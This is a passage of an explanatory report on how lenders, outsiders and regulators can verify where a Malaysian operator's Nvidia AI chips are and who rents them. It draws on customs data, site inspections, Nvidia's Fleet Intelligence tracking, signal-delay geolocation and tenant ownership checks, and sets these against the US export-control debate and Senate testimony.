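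Even then, strict enforcement would give the US a larger lead in the meantime. Rhodium estimates it would double the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. So the dispute is partly about how much the next year or two matter. Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls think they could be decisive, because AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors without human help. They also argue that the US can risk slowing its own development for safety's sake only if China slows down too. Huang and his allies expect such systems to be just another step in AI's normal development, in which case a temporary lead would matter much less.

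The estimates combine several policies, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from renting alone. They also depend on enforcement, and a licence requirement won't change much if operators can hide their customers.

Aolani would lose ByteDance as a customer under strict enforcement, and also under a deal, which would send ByteDance to Aolani's American competitors. Rhodium thinks unregulated remote access must end in either case. A lender should therefore ask whether Aolani could repay its loan without any large Chinese customers.

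## Checking where the chips are and who uses them

Checking whether the machines are still in Malaysia takes different evidence from checking who is computing on them. Customs records, site visits and tracking software can show where Aolani's racks are. A checker needs contracts, bills, logs and ownership records to learn whether ByteDance is using them.

News coverage often confuses where chips are with who uses them, as when newspapers reported that INF Tech's chips in Jakarta were in China. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, listed smuggling and "remote access workarounds" as different ways around the export controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

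### The Supermicro case

Prosecutors in the case against people connected with Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, allege that servers worth about $2.5 billion or more went on to China through a company in Southeast Asia. If they are right, the servers left the location recorded in their paperwork, and a reliable inventory could have revealed it.

The charges against the three defendants remain unproven, although a broker has pleaded guilty. Supermicro itself is not a defendant.

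ByteDance's plan did not require moving the chips out of Malaysia. An inventory showing all 500 racks there would not reveal how many, if any, ByteDance was renting.

### Customs and shipment records

A record in a customs database typically gives the date, sender, recipient, product code, a short description, the quantity or weight, and the declared value. Data companies collect these records where governments release them, and reporters used them to measure Aivres's exports. For Aolani, these records could show that Blackwell racks entered Malaysia, when they arrived, and which company received them.

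But each line of the customs data describes a single border crossing. If the recipient resells the racks to another Malaysian company, customs records nothing new. The named recipient may also be a freight agent or an unfamiliar subsidiary.

A shipment's declared value is a poor guide to the number of chips in it. Indosat got about 2,300 Blackwell chips for $100 million, but at the price implied by the March reports on Aolani, $100 million would buy only about 1,440. Quantity and weight are better guides when the record includes them, since a full rack weighs more than a tonne.

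Missing entries are the most serious problem. C4ADS (2026), the research group that also worked with CBS on Aivres, searched Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips on their way to China. It found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The servers in the Supermicro case are allegedly worth more than 180 times as much. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents and considers its total almost certainly too low. Finding no record of racks leaving Malaysia is therefore very weak evidence that they stayed there.

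C4ADS also looked for chip purchases in China. It found that between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts. Purchase records like these are good evidence that chips reached China, but they don't show how the chips got there. The third route in the report is opaque corporate ownership, with Megaspeed as the example. C4ADS says the company's owners "may have ties" to China, which is a reason to investigate them but not a finding that chips moved.

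### Site visits and serial numbers

A visitor can see whether the racks exist. To check what is inside them and whether they are the ones Aolani bought, the visitor should compare the serial numbers with the sales records from Aivres and Nvidia.

It is better for the visitor to pick serial numbers from the sales records and ask to see those machines than to pick machines on the floor and look them up in the records. The machines on the floor will all match, even if others are missing.

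A random sample can be fairly small. If 50 of the 500 racks were missing, a visitor who checked 20 racks chosen at random would have about a 12% chance of finding all 20 in place. With 45 racks, the chance falls below 1%. Detecting a smaller loss would take a larger sample. The visitor also needs the repair records, because technicians replace faulty trays and some mismatches will be innocent.

A visit covers only one day. The landlord's electricity meter can help between visits, because the full cluster should draw roughly 65 to 76 megawatts. A lasting drop in power use would need an explanation, though idle racks also draw less.

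US officials generally need the cooperation of the company and the host government to inspect a site in Malaysia. The June 2025 check at Megaspeed was voluntary.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's monitoring service for data-centre chips. When Nvidia described it in December 2025, it was optional and meant to help operators find faults and save power. Nvidia said then that its chips had no hardware tracking technology or kill switches, so the service depends on software that the operator installs.

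1. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine and enrols it with a code from Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the machine appears on the operator's dashboard within about five minutes.
2. The agent sends Nvidia readings such as temperature, power use, workload and errors. It can't change the machine's settings and collects only data about the machine, according to Nvidia.
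3. Each Blackwell chip produces a description of its own firmware and settings, signed with a key that belongs to that chip. Nvidia's servers check the signature and compare the description with the expected values, either daily or on demand. This shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it.
4. The operator can download an inventory. The fields listed in Nvidia's *Get inventory report* include each machine's chip model, serial numbers, public network address, city, country and coordinates, and the dates when it joined and left the service. Nvidia can sign the file, which lets a lender detect later edits.

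A complete inventory of the ByteDance cluster would list 9,000 machines with four chips each. The signature check doesn't work on H100s, so the evidence about Aolani's older cluster would be weaker.

### How signal delay limits a chip's distance

The time a machine takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. TechInformed, citing a Reuters report, says Nvidia's software would estimate a chip's location from the time taken to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

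Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from one of Aolani's racks in 4 milliseconds, the rack can be at most 4 × 200 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres away. The southern tip of China's Hainan Island is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds, so the rack cannot be in China. Even if part of the route were a radio link, where signals travel at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit would be 600 kilometres.

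The same reading doesn't prove that the rack is in Malaysia, because the 400-kilometre circle also contains Singapore and part of Indonesia. A second server can narrow down the location. If one in Kuala Lumpur got a reply in 1 millisecond, the rack would be within 100 kilometres of that city and so in Malaysia. A site in Johor is harder to confirm, since it could be only a few dozen kilometres from a data centre in Singapore.

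A long delay is much weaker evidence of location than a short one. If a reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chips could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, possibly in southern China, but a congested or indirect connection could delay a reply from Johor just as much.

The calculation also assumes that the reply came from the rack in question. A fresh reply signed by the chip would confirm this, and TechInformed says the location feature would build on the chips' existing security functions. But the signed data listed in Nvidia's inventory documentation describes the chip and its firmware, not its location, and the documentation doesn't explain how the service determines coordinates. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the current system uses signal delay, while PC Guide says the method is about as accurate as looking up a network address.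 That is usually enough to identify a country, but a network address shows where traffic joins the internet, which may not be where the machine is. A lender should ask Nvidia which method produced the location in a report.

### What an operator could leave out

The biggest gap is machines the operator never enrols. Fleet Intelligence has no record of them, so the inventory won't show them as missing. To find them, a lender has to compare the inventory with Aivres's sales records, chip by chip.

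A machine that stops reporting may be broken, switched off or somewhere else. Operators can have the service remove such machines automatically. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, the service keeps a record of these removals and still includes the machines in inventory reports. But it stores data for 365 days by default, and operators can change that period, so a lender with a four-year loan should save its own copies.

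Operators also name their own sites and can edit their coordinates, according to Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging*. A label such as "Malaysia 1" is therefore not evidence of location. The separate location given for each machine is more useful.

An earlier version of Nvidia's service, since fixed, mistakenly reported duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips, the type in Aolani's racks. Duplicates in an old report therefore don't necessarily mean that anyone falsified it. The report also lists a unique identifier for each chip, which can help distinguish chips that share a serial number.

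These gaps make sense in a maintenance tool, because its users have no reason to hide their machines from it. They matter more now that Nvidia wants to use the tool against smuggling.

### Nvidia's compliance measures of November 2026

Nvidia first made the tool a condition of partnership in Southeast Asia. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies there had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

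On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the US, which includes Aolani. Nvidia says it "will require" the tool, so a checker should ask when Aolani has to comply and whether the requirement covers racks it already owns. Nvidia says customers use the tool to verify their products' identity and location for BIS audits, which suggests that BIS will see records that operators supply rather than monitor the chips directly.

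Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips at the time, a modest number given that Aolani alone expects to have almost half as many by early 2027.

Nvidia also said it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery. It created the post of chief compliance officer, reporting to both the chief executive and the board, and was still considering outside candidates for the job. A new vice president for global intelligence will lead a national security team, and Nvidia's board has set up a committee to oversee export controls. In *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Stanciuc (2026) relays Bloomberg's view that the changes depart from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The timing was probably deliberate, since the changes came the day before Jensen Huang was due to appear before Congress.

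Aolani needs Nvidia's chips and credit support, so Nvidia could enforce the requirement by making a complete inventory a condition of both. An operator that no longer wants new chips or support from Nvidia has less reason to comply.

#### What Huang told the Senate

Huang told senators on 3 December, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

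That is a fair account of the tool's limits, because Nvidia can check the machines that report to it but needs customs officers and investigators to find the rest. The testimony also includes Huang's belief that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, but this doesn't show where the chips went.

The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December, and senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's board members.

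#### Whether Congress will require tracking

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal duty instead of a condition set by Nvidia. As drafted, it would allow facility inspections, signed statements from companies or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review article. These options differ greatly in strength, because a dishonest operator can sign a false statement much more easily than it can shorten a signal's delay. In November senators were considering adding the act to the annual defence bill.

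The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment. Still, its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the industry's objection hard to defend for basic tracking. The objection may be stronger for location signals that have to withstand a determined smuggler.

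### Finding out who uses the chips

Location software can't show who is renting a rack, because the rack sends the same temperature, serial number and coordinates whoever the tenant is. Nvidia's inventory report has no field for the tenant. Nvidia's location service supports separate accounts for cloud companies and their tenants, so its records may show that a tenant exists, but the name on an account may not reveal who owns the tenant.

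To check who uses the chips, the cloud company should first identify its customer. It should record the legal name and registration number of the company that signs the contract, trace that company's ownership to the ultimate parent, and find out where the parent has its headquarters. Offshore companies can hide the ultimate parent, so the cloud company should also ask who guarantees the contract, whose bank account pays the bills and who negotiated the terms. If the customer is a reseller, the cloud company should ask the same questions about the reseller's customers.

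Many operators already do some of this checking. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a base in Malaysia, complained that honest customers there had passed screening and background checks but now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". Rudometkin would accept Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for chips. But it won't replace identity checks, because BIS now needs to know who rents the chips as well as where they are.

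The contract shows how many chips a customer may use and for how long. Checking it is the quickest way to see whether ByteDance is above the legal threshold of about 300 B200s. Invoices show what the customer actually rented, and bank records show who paid.

Comparing usage logs with invoices is a way to check whether the contracts cover every customer. In a 30-day month, 36,000 chips provide 25.9 million chip-hours. If the logs show the chips working 80% of the time, about 20.7 million of those hours were used. If customers paid by the hour and the invoices covered only 12 million, the operator would have to explain the other 8.7 million. They might have gone to testing, free trials, the operator's own work or a customer missing from the list. This comparison doesn't work for a long lease of the whole cluster, because the tenant pays whether or not it uses the chips. The lender should then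 match every rack to a contract instead.

The logs also record which accounts started each job and the network addresses people logged in from. An address in China would be a reason to ask questions, but an address in Singapore wouldn't rule out ByteDance, which has a large AI team there. Logs usually don't show what a model is for, so a claim that some of the work qualifies for the exemption for recommender systems would need evidence from ByteDance.

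A lender can secure all this before it lends. Macquarie's loan to Nscale, which included a duty to monitor how Spring used the chips, is a useful precedent.

### Records to obtain for the Aolani cluster

| Who is checking | Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Malaysian import records, searched under the names of Aolani's subsidiaries | Whether racks arrived and roughly when, but not whether they are still there |
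| Outsider | Company registers in Singapore and Malaysia | Which Aolani companies exist and whether a lender or customer has registered security over the racks |
| Lender | Aivres's list of serial numbers and a signed Fleet Intelligence inventory | Which of the purchased chips are reporting, and the location the service gives for them |
| Lender | A site visit and the landlord's meter readings | Whether the sampled racks are there, and whether the site draws enough power for the full cluster |
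| Lender | Rental contracts, invoices and bank receipts | Who rents the chips, how many, and who pays |
| Lender | Ownership records for each tenant | Whether a tenant belongs to ByteDance |
| Regulator | Nvidia's and Aivres's sales records | How many chips Aolani should have |
| Regulator | Malaysian export permits and customs declarations | Whether Aolani has declared sending any racks or trays abroad |
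| Regulator | Aolani's contracts and access logs | Whether ByteDance's use is above the licence threshold |
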